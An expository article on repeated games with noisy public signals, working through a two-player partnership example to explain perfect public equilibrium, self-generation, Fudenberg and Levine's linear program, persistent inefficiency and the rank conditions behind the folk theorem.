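# Persistent inefficiency in repeated games: unidentifiable deviations and strongly symmetric equilibria

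## Repeated games in which actions are seen only through noisy signals

A repeated game models a long relationship. The same players face the same decision every period, and each can base their actions on what happened before. Economists use such games to study cartels, work teams, and firms that deal with the same suppliers for years. In all of these, players cooperate largely because they expect to be rewarded or punished later.

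Players in a repeated game often cannot see each other's actions. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) lists several cases: firms in a cartel that observe the market price but not each other's output, team members who learn only whether their joint project succeeded, and customers who find out whether a product is good but not how much care went into making it. What they observe depends partly on choices and partly on luck. In some of these games patient players still do almost as well as if they saw everything, but in others part of the possible gain is unattainable however patient they are.

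### The stage game and the folk theorem

The game that the players repeat is the stage game. The running example is a partnership between two people, each of whom either works or shirks. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, uses the same payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 works | Player 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 works** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 shirks** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

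Shirking gives a player one unit more than working, whatever the partner does (3 rather than 2 if the partner works, 0 rather than −1 if the partner shirks). If the two meet only once, both shirk and get 0. This is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, meaning the only pair of actions in which each is a best reply to the other. Both would be better off if both worked and got 2 each. Those payoffs are efficient, meaning no other feasible pair gives one player more without giving the other less. They also have the highest total, 4, compared with 2 when only one partner works.

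To compare streams of payoffs, players weigh next period's payoff by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, relative to this period's. If a player receives u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, the average discounted payoff is

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ makes the weights add up to 1, so a payoff of 2 in every period is worth 2. A payoff of 3 in the first period and 0 afterwards is worth 3(1 − δ), which is 0.3 at δ = 0.9 and 0.03 at δ = 0.99. Players are patient when δ is near 1, so no single period matters much to them.

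Suppose first that the partners do see each other's actions. They can then use a strategy called grim trigger, in which both work as long as both have always worked, and shirk forever once anyone has shirked. A partner who follows it gets 2 every period, while one who shirks gets 3 once and 0 from then on, a discounted average of 3(1 − δ). Working is therefore at least as good as shirking whenever δ is at least 1/3. The punishment is as harsh as it could be, but it doesn't lower the partners' payoffs because nobody ever triggers it.

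The folk theorem is the general form of this result. A payoff is individually rational if it is at least what a player can secure when the others try to minimize it. In the partnership that is 0, which a player can always get by shirking. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that sufficiently patient players who see each other's actions can reach any feasible, individually rational payoffs in equilibrium, provided there are two players or the set of payoffs meets a mild condition. These payoffs include 2 each, lopsided outcomes such as 1 for player 1 and 7/3 for player 2, and low ones such as 0.1 each. The theorem doesn't predict which of them patient players will reach.

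The partners get the lopsided outcome if both work with probability 2/3 and player 1 works alone with probability 1/3. To coordinate this way, they need something like a die that both see before each period, which game theorists call public randomization. It is also useful for punishment, since the partners can agree to end their cooperation with some probability rather than for certain. Assuming public randomization is mostly a convenience. Wolitzky notes that the payoffs players can reach in the limit, as δ approaches 1, are the same without it, because players can rotate their actions in a fixed pattern instead.

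### The two-signal partnership

Now hide the actions. At the end of each period both partners see only whether the outcome was good or bad, with these probabilities:

| Who works | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One of them | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A public signal is an outcome that all players see and whose probabilities depend on their actions. Wolitzky leaves the three probabilities of a good outcome general, as p, q and r; here they are p = 0.9, q = 0.6 and r = 0.3. A bad outcome is four times as likely when one partner shirks as when neither does, so the signal is informative about effort, but it is never conclusive. Even when both partners work, the outcome is bad in one period in ten on average. When one partner shirks, the probability of a bad outcome is 0.4 whichever partner it is.

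A partner's own payoff need not reveal what the other partner did. Suppose each partner receives 7 after a good outcome and loses 3 after a bad one, and working costs 4. If both work, each expects 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 3 − 4 = 2. If only one works, that partner expects 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 3 − 4 = −1, and the one who shirks expects 3. If both shirk, each expects 0. These are the payoffs in the first table, but what a partner actually receives depends only on the outcome and on that partner's own effort, so a partner can learn from it only whether the outcome was good or bad.

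Signals can also be private, as when each firm sees its own sales but not its rivals'. This case is much harder to analyze because the players do not share a record of what has happened.

### Public strategies and perfect public equilibrium

In the partnership, the public history is the list of past outcomes, which all players see. After three periods there are eight possible histories. A public strategy is a rule that determines a player's action from this history alone. "Work until the first bad outcome, then shirk" is a public strategy, but "shirk today if I shirked yesterday" is not, because only the player knows whether they shirked.

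A perfect public equilibrium (PPE) is a set of public strategies, one for each player, that are best replies to one another after every public history, including those the players did not expect to reach. *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) explains why this definition is workable. When actions are hidden, a player may be unsure what the others have done. But if the others' future behaviour depends only on the public record, that uncertainty does not affect anyone's choice, so there is no need to track beliefs about the past.

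The restriction to public strategies is fairly mild. A player whose opponents all use public strategies gains nothing from using a private one. Wolitzky also shows that for any sequential equilibrium (the usual concept for games with hidden actions) in which players do not randomize, there is a PPE with the same outcomes. When players do randomize privately, strategies that use private memory sometimes reach payoffs that no PPE can.

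PPE is convenient because after any public history the players face the same infinitely repeated game again, and their play from then on is itself a PPE of that game. A player's continuation payoff, which is the average discounted payoff from the next period on, must therefore be a payoff that some PPE delivers. Incentives come entirely from the way continuation payoffs vary with the signal. Recent papers still use this framework. Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, computes the whole set of PPE payoffs for two-player games with public randomization, and *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) adopts the same solution concept.

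### Why plain grim trigger fails patient partners

Grim trigger has an obvious counterpart here: work as long as every outcome has been good, and shirk forever after the first bad one. Let V be each partner's average payoff while the record is still clean. Both work today and get 2. With probability 0.9 the outcome is good and they carry on as before; with probability 0.1 it is bad and they get 0 from then on. So

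V = 2(1 − δ) + δ(0.9V + 0.1 × 0), which gives V = 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 0.9δ).

A partner who shirks today gets 3 instead of 2, but the chance that cooperation survives falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The payoff from shirking once is 3(1 − δ) + 0.6δV. Working is at least as good if δ is 2/3 or more, so noise raises the minimum patience the partners need from 1/3 to 2/3.

What happens above that threshold is stranger. The more patient the partners are, the less they get:

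| Discount factor δ | Average payoff of an honest pair | Weight on the first ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 65% |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 1% |

The last column shows why. An honest pair works for ten periods on average before the first bad outcome ends cooperation, regardless of δ. Impatient partners care mainly about those ten periods, but the more patient the partners are, the more weight they give to the permanent shirking that follows. As δ approaches 1, the average payoff therefore falls to 0, the payoff from never cooperating.

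When the bad outcome arrives, both partners put it down to bad luck, since each knows the other had good reason to work. They still stop working, because if they forgave every bad outcome, neither would have had a reason to work in the first place. Stopping is also rational for each of them, since shirking is the best reply once each expects the other to shirk. With visible actions, the harshness of grim trigger did no harm because players never used the punishment, but here even honest players eventually suffer it.

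The partners can do better with lighter punishments, such as shirking for only a limited time after a bad outcome or using public randomization to overlook some bad outcomes. The collapse to 0 is therefore due to one strategy and does not show how well the partners could do in the best equilibrium.

### Persistent inefficiency

The partners cannot sustain an average of exactly 2 each, as Levin shows in a short argument. No combination of actions yields a total above 4, so they can average 2 each only if both work in every period, after every signal. But then their future actions do not depend on the signal, so a partner who shirks gains 1 today and loses nothing later. With noisy signals, some efficiency loss is generally unavoidable at any δ below 1.

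Persistent inefficiency, also called limiting or nonnegligible inefficiency, is a gap between the best equilibrium payoffs and the efficient ones that does not vanish as δ approaches 1. It differs from the loss that impatient players suffer, which more patience would eliminate, and from the loss caused by choosing a needlessly harsh strategy. Fudenberg and Levine (1994), in *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*, give a general method for computing the payoffs that PPE can achieve in the limit, even in games where the folk theorem fails. One of their examples is a simple partnership.

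Noise alone does not produce persistent inefficiency. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that the folk theorem still holds with noisy public signals if, roughly, players can use the signals to tell one player's deviation from another's. So when inefficiency persists among long-lived players, they must be unable to make that distinction or to act on it.

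In the introduction to *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) trace the known examples of persistent inefficiency to two causes. The first appears in a partnership studied by Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in which each player has many possible actions but there are only two possible outcomes. Many different combinations of effort therefore produce the same outcome probabilities, and a bad outcome does not reveal whose effort fell short. In the cartels analysed by Green and Porter (1984) and Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), the cause is a restriction to symmetric equilibria, in which all firms behave alike after every history. The inefficiency disappears once the firms may treat each other differently.

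### When some players live for only one period

The article studies a third cause of inefficiency, which would remain even if actions were perfectly observed. Suppose that player 1 lives forever but meets a new partner every period, who plays only once. The newcomer does not care about the future, so in the partnership every newcomer shirks. Player 1 then gets 0 from shirking and −1 otherwise, and so shirks as well. It would help if the newcomer moved first and player 1 could see the choice before responding, because player 1 could then punish shirking immediately.

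In a game with short-lived players, what they do must always be a best reply for that one period. The natural benchmark for the long-lived player is the best payoff that respects this constraint, and Fudenberg and colleagues show that even a very patient player may fall short of it. In their example the long-lived player 1 chooses up or down, and a short-lived player 2 chooses left, middle or right:

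| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
| **Down** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

Player 2 is willing to choose left only if player 1 randomizes, playing down with a probability between 1/2 and 100/101. Player 1 does best by playing each action half the time against left, for an average payoff of 3. A patient player 1 could get 3 in equilibrium if everyone could inspect the randomization afterwards, but can get at most 2 at any δ if others see only the action itself.

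To prove the bound, let v be player 1's best equilibrium payoff and consider the first period. If player 1 plays up for certain, player 2 answers with middle and player 1 gets 0 today. Otherwise player 1 plays down with some probability, so down must be at least as good as up. The equilibrium payoff is then what player 1 gets by playing down, which is at most 2 today and at most v afterwards. In either case v is at most 2(1 − δ) + δv, so v is at most 2. Up gives player 1 more today, so it must lead to a worse future or player 1 would never choose down. Player 1 sometimes plays up, so that worse future does occur. Long-lived players avoid this loss because they need not randomize while things are going well; the threat of punishment is enough to hold each of them to a fixed action.

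Fudenberg and Levine (1989) take the same payoffs but assume that the public signal is wrong about player 1's action with a small probability. Playing down then sometimes looks like playing up and leads to the worse future, so player 1's best payoff is strictly below 2 however large δ is. It approaches 2 only as the errors become rare. If player 2 were long-lived too, the same errors would leave the limiting payoffs unchanged, because the signal in this game is good enough for the folk theorem.

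## Transferring future payoffs and destroying them

Working lowers a player's payoff today by one unit, which the player can recover only through a continuation payoff that is higher after a good outcome than after a bad one. In the two-signal partnership, a player whose partner works raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.6 to 0.9 by working too. Today's payoff has weight 1 − δ in the average and the future has weight δ, so the continuation payoff must be higher after a good outcome by at least (1 − δ)/(0.3δ). This minimum gap is 0.37 at δ = 0.9 and 0.034 at δ = 0.99. Patient players need only a small gap because it applies to their average payoff over the whole future.

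The partners can create this gap in two ways. Suppose each expects an average of 1.5 after a good outcome. After a bad one, they could move to 1.4 for player 1 and 1.6 for player 2, a value transfer that keeps their total at 3. They could also move to 1.4 each, which is value destruction because their total falls to 2.8. The transfer preserves the total but gives player 2 a reason to want a bad outcome. Value destruction gives both a reason to work, but because bad outcomes also happen by chance, the partners sometimes lose payoff even when both worked. How close they can get to efficiency therefore depends on how much they can rely on transfers.

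### The promise-keeping and incentive constraints

Suppose the players are to take actions a today. Let uᵢ(a) be player i's payoff today, Pr(y | a) the probability of signal y, and wᵢ(y) player i's continuation payoff after that signal. Player i's average payoff vᵢ is then

vᵢ = (1 − δ)uᵢ(a) + δ Σ Pr(y | a) wᵢ(y),

where the sum runs over all signals. Wolitzky calls this the promise-keeping constraint: a player who expects vᵢ must actually get it from today's payoff and the continuation payoffs together. The incentive constraint is that player i cannot do better with any other action aᵢ′ while the others keep to theirs, written a₋ᵢ:

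vᵢ ≥ (1 − δ)uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) + δ Σ Pr(y | aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) wᵢ(y).

Actions are enforceable on a set of payoffs W if some continuation payoffs from W satisfy every player's incentive constraint. If these continuation payoffs also satisfy the promise-keeping constraint for payoffs v, then W generates v.

The continuation payoffs work like bonuses and fines in an employment contract. But an employer can write any bonus into a contract, whereas the rewards in a repeated game consist of the players' later actions, which they must be willing to take when the time comes.

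### Self-generation

This creates a circular problem, because the payoffs possible today depend on those possible tomorrow. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, solved it by working with sets of payoffs instead of strategies. A set W is self-generating if every payoff in W can be supported with continuation payoffs that are also in W. Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is a PPE payoff.

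Grim trigger at δ = 0.9 is a small example with only two payoff pairs, 1.05 each while the record is clean and 0 each once a bad outcome has occurred. To generate 1.05 each, both partners work today, stay at 1.05 after a good outcome and move to 0 after a bad one. Promise-keeping holds because this plan gives each partner exactly 1.05, and the incentive constraint holds because δ is above 2/3, the minimum for grim trigger. To generate 0 each, both shirk today and continue at 0 whatever happens. The two pairs therefore form a self-generating set, so both are PPE payoffs.

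The general proof builds the strategies one period at a time. For any payoffs in W, there are actions for today and continuation payoffs in W that generate them. Whatever signal arrives, the continuation payoffs are again in W, so the same step gives tomorrow's actions, and so on forever. This gives each player a public strategy. Nobody gains by deviating once and then returning to the strategy, and with discounting and bounded payoffs, this also rules out gains from longer deviations. Without the bound, the construction could appear to support a payoff of 10 for two partners who always shirk, by promising them 10/δ tomorrow, 10/δ² the day after and so on, although they would never receive anything.

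The set of all PPE payoffs is self-generating, since the continuation payoffs of a PPE are PPE payoffs, and it is the largest bounded self-generating set. This also gives a way to compute it. The first round starts with all feasible payoffs and keeps those that this set generates. Each later round keeps the payoffs generated by the set left from the previous round. The sets shrink towards the set of PPE payoffs, and each round involves only one-period problems.

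If players have public randomization, more patience never removes a PPE payoff. Suppose certain continuation payoffs support a payoff v at one discount factor. At a higher one, the players can move each continuation payoff part of the way towards v, because smaller differences are enough to maintain incentives when the future has more weight. Public randomization makes these intermediate payoffs available. Wolitzky notes that without it, the set of PPE payoffs in some games does not always grow with δ, even when δ is close to 1.

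### Fudenberg and Levine's linear program

When players are patient, we can avoid computing the whole set at each δ. Fudenberg and Levine (1994) reduced the problem to a family of one-period problems, each of which is to find the highest weighted sum of payoffs that some actions can support.

Choose weights λ₁ and λ₂ for the two players' payoffs. Equal weights pick out the highest total, and a negative weight makes it possible to look for a player's lowest payoff. Then fix today's actions a, which may be randomized. It helps to measure changes in continuation payoffs in units of today's payoff, by defining

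xᵢ(y) = δ(wᵢ(y) − vᵢ)/(1 − δ).

The problem is to choose v and x to make λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ as large as possible, subject to these constraints:

- Promise-keeping: vᵢ = uᵢ(a) + Σ Pr(y | a) xᵢ(y) for each player.
- Incentives: vᵢ ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) + Σ Pr(y | aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) xᵢ(y) for each player and each alternative action.
- No value creation: λ₁x₁(y) + λ₂x₂(y) ≤ 0 after every signal.

This is a linear program, since the objective and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. The last constraint lets continuation payoffs transfer or destroy weighted value but not create it. The players are already in the equilibrium with the highest weighted payoff, and continuation payoffs are also equilibrium payoffs, so their weighted sum cannot be higher.

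The solution is the score of actions a for these weights. The score does not depend on the discount factor δ, which has dropped out of the constraints. If transfers alone can provide the incentives, the score equals the weighted sum of today's payoffs. Otherwise it is usually lower, by the value that the players expect to destroy.

*Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi, 2007) points out an exception while correcting a lemma in the 1994 article. If some signal occurs only when a player deviates, the players can threaten to destroy value after it, and they never have to carry out the threat if no one deviates. In the partnership, this would require the outcome to be good every time both players work.

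### From scores to equilibrium payoffs

Let k(λ) be the highest score that any actions achieve for weights λ. The payoffs whose weighted sum is at most k(λ) form a half-space. With two players, this is everything on one side of a straight line. The set M consists of the payoffs that lie in the half-spaces for all weights.

Fudenberg and Levine proved that all PPE payoffs lie in M for every δ, and that the set of PPE payoffs converges to M as δ approaches 1 if M has full dimension. In a two-player game, full dimension means that M has positive area, so it is not a line segment or a point.

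The bound follows from the rule against value creation. Suppose some PPE gave a weighted sum above k(λ), and take the PPE with the highest weighted sum. None of its continuation payoffs has a higher weighted sum, so it satisfies every constraint in the program. Its weighted sum therefore cannot exceed k(λ), a contradiction. The argument holds however patient the players are.

The proof of convergence requires showing that payoffs inside M are self-generating when δ is high. Fudenberg and Levine gave the argument in their 1989 working paper, using a set W with a smooth boundary that lies slightly inside M. In the linear program, players can transfer value along a straight line, but the boundary of W curves away from that line, so some continuation payoffs might fall outside W. When players are patient, however, the transfers are small, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over short distances.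 On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 along the tangent ends 0.005 outside the circle, while a step of 0.01 ends only 0.00005 outside. The step shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ and the overshoot in proportion to (1 − δ)². Because W lies strictly inside M, the players have slack, which shrinks only in proportion to 1 − δ. At high δ the slack therefore exceeds the overshoot, and all the continuation payoffs fit inside W.

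If M is only a line segment or a point, it contains no such smooth set and may be larger than the true limit. Fudenberg and colleagues extended the method to these cases by confining the continuation payoffs to the line or plane that contains M, solving the program again, and repeating until the dimensions match. The extended method also covers players who restrict their own behaviour, for instance by always acting alike.

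### The bound for the two-signal partnership

For the partnership, equal weights of 1 give the highest joint payoff. Suppose both partners are to work. Shirking would give either of them one extra unit today and lower the chance of a good outcome from p = 0.9 to q = 0.6. To deter it, xᵢ must be higher after a good outcome than after a bad one by at least

1/(p − q) = 1/0.3 = 10/3.

A transfer cannot give both partners enough reason to work at once. If player 1 loses 10/3 to player 2 after a bad outcome, player 1 has enough reason to work, but player 2 gains from bad outcomes and has even more reason to shirk. The bad outcome is equally strong evidence against each of them, as Wolitzky explains, so it doesn't show who should pay whom.

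Adding the two incentive constraints shows how much value the partners must destroy. Their joint continuation value must be at least 20/3 lower after a bad outcome than after a good one. It cannot rise after a good outcome, since that would create value, so it has to fall by at least 20/3 after a bad one. The cheapest way to satisfy both constraints is to change nothing after a good outcome and have each partner lose 10/3 after a bad one. Bad outcomes happen with probability 0.1 even when both work, so the expected joint loss is

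2(1 − p)/(p − q) = 2 × 0.1/0.3 = 2/3.

The score is therefore 4 − 2/3 = 10/3.

The partners might instead have only one of them work at a time. Suppose player 1 works and player 2 shirks. Player 1's effort raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.3 to 0.6, so player 1 again needs a gap of 10/3. This time player 1 can transfer future payoff to player 2 after a bad outcome, because player 2 is supposed to shirk and needs no incentive to work. No future payoff is destroyed, but the partners' payoffs add up to only 2.

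| Who works | Joint payoff today | Expected value destroyed | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 2/3 | 10/3 |
| One of them | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Randomizing does not help either. Each partner who works adds 2 to the joint payoff and 0.3 to the probability of a good outcome, whatever the other does. A partner who works with any positive probability therefore needs the same gap of 10/3. If the partners work with probabilities s and t, both above 0, the score is 4(s + t) − 14/3, which is highest when both work for certain. If each works with probability 0.9, the score falls from 3.33 to 2.53, because the partners produce less and see more bad outcomes.

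This depends on the numbers. If the chance of a good outcome were 0.9 when both work, 0.8 when one does and 0.1 when neither does, a player's effort would matter much more when the partner shirks. A partner who occasionally shirks would therefore make the signal more informative about the player's effort. The score would be 2 if both worked for certain and about 2.08 if each worked with probability 0.95.

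With the original numbers, no PPE gives the partners an average joint payoff above 10/3 per period, 2/3 less than the possible 4, however patient they are. Patience doesn't reduce this loss because it has two effects that cancel out. As δ rises, a smaller drop in continuation payoffs deters shirking in any one period, but the partners also care more about future periods, when they will face the same risk of a bad outcome.

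The bound is also exact. Plain grim trigger gives each partner 5/3 at δ = 2/3. With public randomization, payoffs that are possible at one δ remain possible at every higher δ, so more patient partners can also get 5/3 each, though they need a milder trigger strategy.

Solving the program for all other weights gives the whole limit set, a four-sided region with these corners:

| Player 1 | Player 2 |
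|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 5/11 | 25/11 |
| 5/3 | 5/3 |
| 25/11 | 5/11 |

The region has an area, so the convergence theorem applies. The region excludes very unequal payoffs as well as efficient ones. If the partners could see each other's actions, patient players could get close to payoffs of 0 for player 1 and 8/3 for player 2. Because they can't, player 2 must get 0 if player 1 gets exactly 0. Player 2 cannot be working today, because player 1 could then shirk and get more than 0. Player 1's continuation payoff must also be 0 after both outcomes, since it can't be negative and either outcome can occur if player 1 shirks. Player 1 then has no reason to work, and the same argument applies in every later period.

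In 1994, Fudenberg and Levine applied the program to a simple partnership and to an investment game between two competing capitalists whose conduct is hidden. Both capitalists may be worse off if their firms merge and they split the profits. The merger makes each owner's reward depend on a shared result, as in the partnership.

### Computing payoffs at a fixed discount factor

The set M equals the set of PPE payoffs only in the limit. At a given δ the set of PPE payoffs may be much smaller, and researchers usually compute it by repeating the shrinking procedure of Abreu and colleagues. Karabegovic's two-player algorithm is a practical version of this procedure for strategies without private randomization, and it handles games with up to three actions per player and up to four signals.

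With public randomization, the set of payoffs in each round is a polygon. For each pair of actions, the algorithm finds the payoffs that satisfy promise-keeping and incentives with continuation payoffs from the current polygon. The smallest convex polygon that contains all of these becomes the input for the next round. The number of corners grows quickly. In one example the first 17 rounds took about 64 hours. Karabegovic cut this to about ten minutes by dropping corners that barely affected the shape, which lost some accuracy. Since the procedure must stop after finitely many rounds, it generally gives an upper bound on the PPE payoffs.

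That example has the same payoffs as the two-signal partnership but a noisier signal. The chance of a good outcome is 2/3 if both work, 1/2 if only one does and 1/4 if neither does. At δ = 0.9 the procedure converged by the 44th round. At δ = 0.8 or below, mutual shirking was the only equilibrium outcome left.

The linear program shows that cooperation is difficult in this game even for very patient players. To make both partners work, each must lose 6 after a bad outcome, which has probability 1/3 even if both work. The expected joint loss is 4, which equals the partners' gain from working together. So without private randomization, no PPE gives them a joint payoff above 2, the total when one of them works alone.

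Karabegovic's other example is a duopoly in which each firm chooses one of three output levels and both see the same signal, which has four possible values. At δ = 0.9, the computed set of equilibrium payoffs covers nearly all feasible, individually rational payoffs, even though the signal is noisy. At δ = 0.5 or below, only the equilibrium of the one-period game remains. The signal in effect combines two separate noisy readings, one of each firm's output, so the firms can use transfers of future payoffs to punish whichever one appears to have deviated.

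## Telling one player's deviation from another's

Transfers can motivate two players at once only if the signals respond differently to each player's deviations. In their 1994 folk theorem, Fudenberg and colleagues expressed this requirement as conditions on the rank of a matrix. Checking these conditions requires only the signal probabilities, not the players' payoffs or patience.

### Three rank conditions

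Fix the actions that the players are supposed to take and pick one player. That player's matrix has a row for each action the player could choose while the others keep to theirs, and a column for each signal. When both partners in the two-signal partnership are supposed to work, player 1's matrix is:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 works** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Player 1 shirks** | 0.6 | 0.4 |

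The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Here the rank is 2.

Individual full rank means that the rank of a player's matrix equals the number of that player's actions. This requires more than a different set of probabilities for each action. Suppose player 1 could also make a medium effort, with a 0.75 chance of a good outcome. The medium row is halfway between the other two, so working half the time and shirking half the time would produce the same probabilities as always making a medium effort. The rank stays at 2 although there are now three actions. Individual full rank needs at least as many signals as the player has actions, a requirement Levin considers arguably quite strong.

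If the condition holds, some continuation payoffs make the player indifferent among all actions. These payoffs solve a linear system with one equation per action and one unknown per signal, which has a solution because its rows are linearly independent. A gap of 10/3 between the continuation payoffs after the two outcomes, in units of today's payoff, is enough to motivate each partner considered alone.

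To compare two players, stack one player's matrix on top of the other's. Pairwise identifiability holds if

rank of the stacked matrix = rank of player 1's matrix + rank of player 2's matrix − 1.

The 1 is subtracted because the two matrices always overlap. The row for "both work" is in both players' matrices, so the stacked matrix contains it twice. If the players are supposed to randomize, the matrices may have no row in common, but they still overlap because averaging either player's rows, using the probabilities that player is supposed to play, gives the same overall signal probabilities. Any further overlap would mean, roughly, that the two players can shift the signal probabilities in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions.

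Pairwise full rank means that the stacked matrix has rank |A₁| + |A₂| − 1, where |A₁| and |A₂| are the two players' numbers of actions. This is the highest possible rank, and the condition combines pairwise identifiability with individual full rank for both players.

### The ranks with two signals and with four

For two partners with two actions each, pairwise full rank requires the stacked matrix to have rank 3. In the two-signal partnership, this matrix has four rows but only two distinct ones, because the signal probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 whichever player shirks. Its rank is therefore 2, so pairwise identifiability fails even though each partner satisfies individual full rank. Changing the probabilities would not produce pairwise full rank, since a matrix with two columns cannot have rank 3.

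Wolitzky compares this with a partnership in which each player has a separate signal. Let player 1's signal be good with probability 0.9 if player 1 works and 0.6 if player 1 shirks, let the same hold for player 2, and draw the two signals independently. There are now four possible public signals, with player 1's part listed first:

| | Good, good | Good, bad | Bad, good | Bad, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
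| **Both work** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| **Only player 1 shirks** | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| **Only player 2 shirks** | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

These three rows are linearly independent, so the stacked matrix has rank 3 and pairwise full rank holds. Player 1's shirking mostly makes "bad, good" more likely, while player 2's makes "good, bad" more likely.

The partners can now rely on transfers alone. A player whose own signal is bad gives up 10/3 to the other. Shirking raises the chance of this transfer from 0.1 to 0.4, so a shirker gives up 1 more on average, which cancels the gain from shirking. If both work, the expected transfers offset each other and the joint payoff stays at 4, whereas it could not exceed 10/3 in the two-signal partnership.

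If the partners can also pay each other money, they get exactly 2 each without being infinitely patient. In Wolitzky's version, a player with a bad signal pays 10/3, and both shirk forever if the player refuses. At δ = 0.9, the payment lowers the player's average payoff by 0.33, while refusing would forfeit future cooperation worth 1.8. Without money, the partners have to compensate each other through future actions. For example, player 1 might have to work for some time while player 2 shirks.

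The rank conditions concern whether deviations look different, however slight the difference. Suppose the bad outcome in the original partnership comes in two kinds, say a late project and a faulty one. Each has probability 0.05 if both players work. If only player 1 shirks, the probabilities are 0.21 for late and 0.19 for faulty, and if only player 2 shirks, these are reversed. The probability of a good outcome is still 0.9 if both work and 0.6 if one shirks. The stacked matrix now has rank 3, so transfers alone can deter shirking if player 1 pays player 2 after a late project and player 2 pays player 1 after a faulty one.

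But the payment has to be 50 instead of 10/3, because shirking makes a player only 0.02 more likely to pay than to be paid. In average payoff, this is a transfer of 5.6 at δ = 0.9, far more than the partnership can provide, and 0.05 at δ = 0.999. The partners need to be much more patient than with separate signals, but their loss disappears as δ approaches 1. If the two kinds of bad outcome were equally likely whoever shirked, the joint loss would be at least 2/3, however patient they were.

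### The theorem and its assumptions

A reader's memo, *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), compares several versions of the theorem. In a Nash-threat version, players reach payoffs that are better for everyone than those of some equilibrium of the stage game. The minmax version also covers lower payoffs, down to what each player can secure when the others try to minimize that player's payoff.

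| Version | What the signals must satisfy | Payoffs that patient players can approach |
|---|---|---|
| Nash threat, pure actions | Pairwise identifiability for all combinations of pure actions | All feasible payoffs that make everyone better off than a stage-game equilibrium |
| Nash threat, mixed actions | Pairwise full rank for at least one combination of actions, possibly randomized | The same |
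| Minmax | The conditions of a Nash-threat version, and individual full rank for all combinations of pure actions | All feasible, individually rational payoffs |

With more than two players, every pair must satisfy the pairwise conditions. Levin states the mixed condition so that different pairs may satisfy it at different combinations of actions. The set of feasible, individually rational payoffs must also have full dimension.

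In the partnership, the Nash-threat and minmax versions cover the same payoffs because mutual shirking gives each partner 0, which is also the least a partner can be held to. They differ in a duopoly where both firms earn a profit in the one-period equilibrium but either could flood the market and leave the other with nothing. The minmax version lets firms use this threat. Flooding the market is costly, so the firm that does it needs a reward, and the signals must show whether it carried out the punishment. Individual full rank ensures that they do, and Wolitzky requires it only for the players who carry out the punishment, at the actions they use for it.

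The pure-action version does not need individual full rank because each player's payoff depends only on that player's own action and the public signal, as in the partnership. Suppose one player could profitably deviate from efficient actions without changing the signal probabilities. The other players' expected payoffs would stay the same, because they would take the same actions and face the same signal probabilities. The deviation would then make one player better off without making anyone worse off, which is impossible if the original actions were efficient. Any profitable deviation from efficient actions must therefore change the signal probabilities, so continuation payoffs can deter it.

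The difference between pairwise full rank and pairwise identifiability matters when players have many actions. Suppose each of two partners has a separate signal, which is good with probability 0.9, 0.75 or 0.6 if that partner's effort is high, medium or low. Pairwise full rank would require a rank of 5, which is impossible because the two signals have only four combinations. But each player's matrix has rank 2 and the stacked matrix has rank 3, so pairwise identifiability holds. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, also note that pairwise identifiability can hold with fewer signals than pairwise full rank.

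Fudenberg and Yamamoto also drop the assumption that the players know the signal probabilities. Two partners may know that effort helps without knowing by how much, so a run of bad outcomes could mean a hard project or a shirking partner. Their folk theorem adds the condition, roughly, that the signals reveal the true probabilities even if one of any two players deviates. The folk theorem holds in one of their partnership examples. In another, payoffs can stay bounded away from efficiency, even though the partners could approach efficiency if they knew the probabilities from the start.

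### How the proof works

Much of the proof shows that transfers can provide the incentives. Suppose two players' payoffs have positive weights and every gain for player 1 comes from player 2, so that the weighted total never changes. The only unknown for each signal is then the size of the transfer. Each action of either player gives an equation that makes the player indifferent between that action and the prescribed one. The row that the two matrices share gives the same equation twice, namely that the transfers average zero if nobody deviates. Under pairwise full rank, the remaining equations are independent, so they have a solution. The partnership with separate signals has three equations and four unknowns. With two signals, it has only two unknowns, and the equations contradict each other.

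When only pairwise identifiability holds, the players may not be indifferent among all their actions. Lemma 5.5 of the 1994 article covers this case. If some continuation payoffs can support a pairwise identifiable combination of pure actions, then transfers alone can support it. Songzi Du later found that the original proof was wrong, but the lemma still holds, and the authors gave a new proof in a 2008 *Erratum*.

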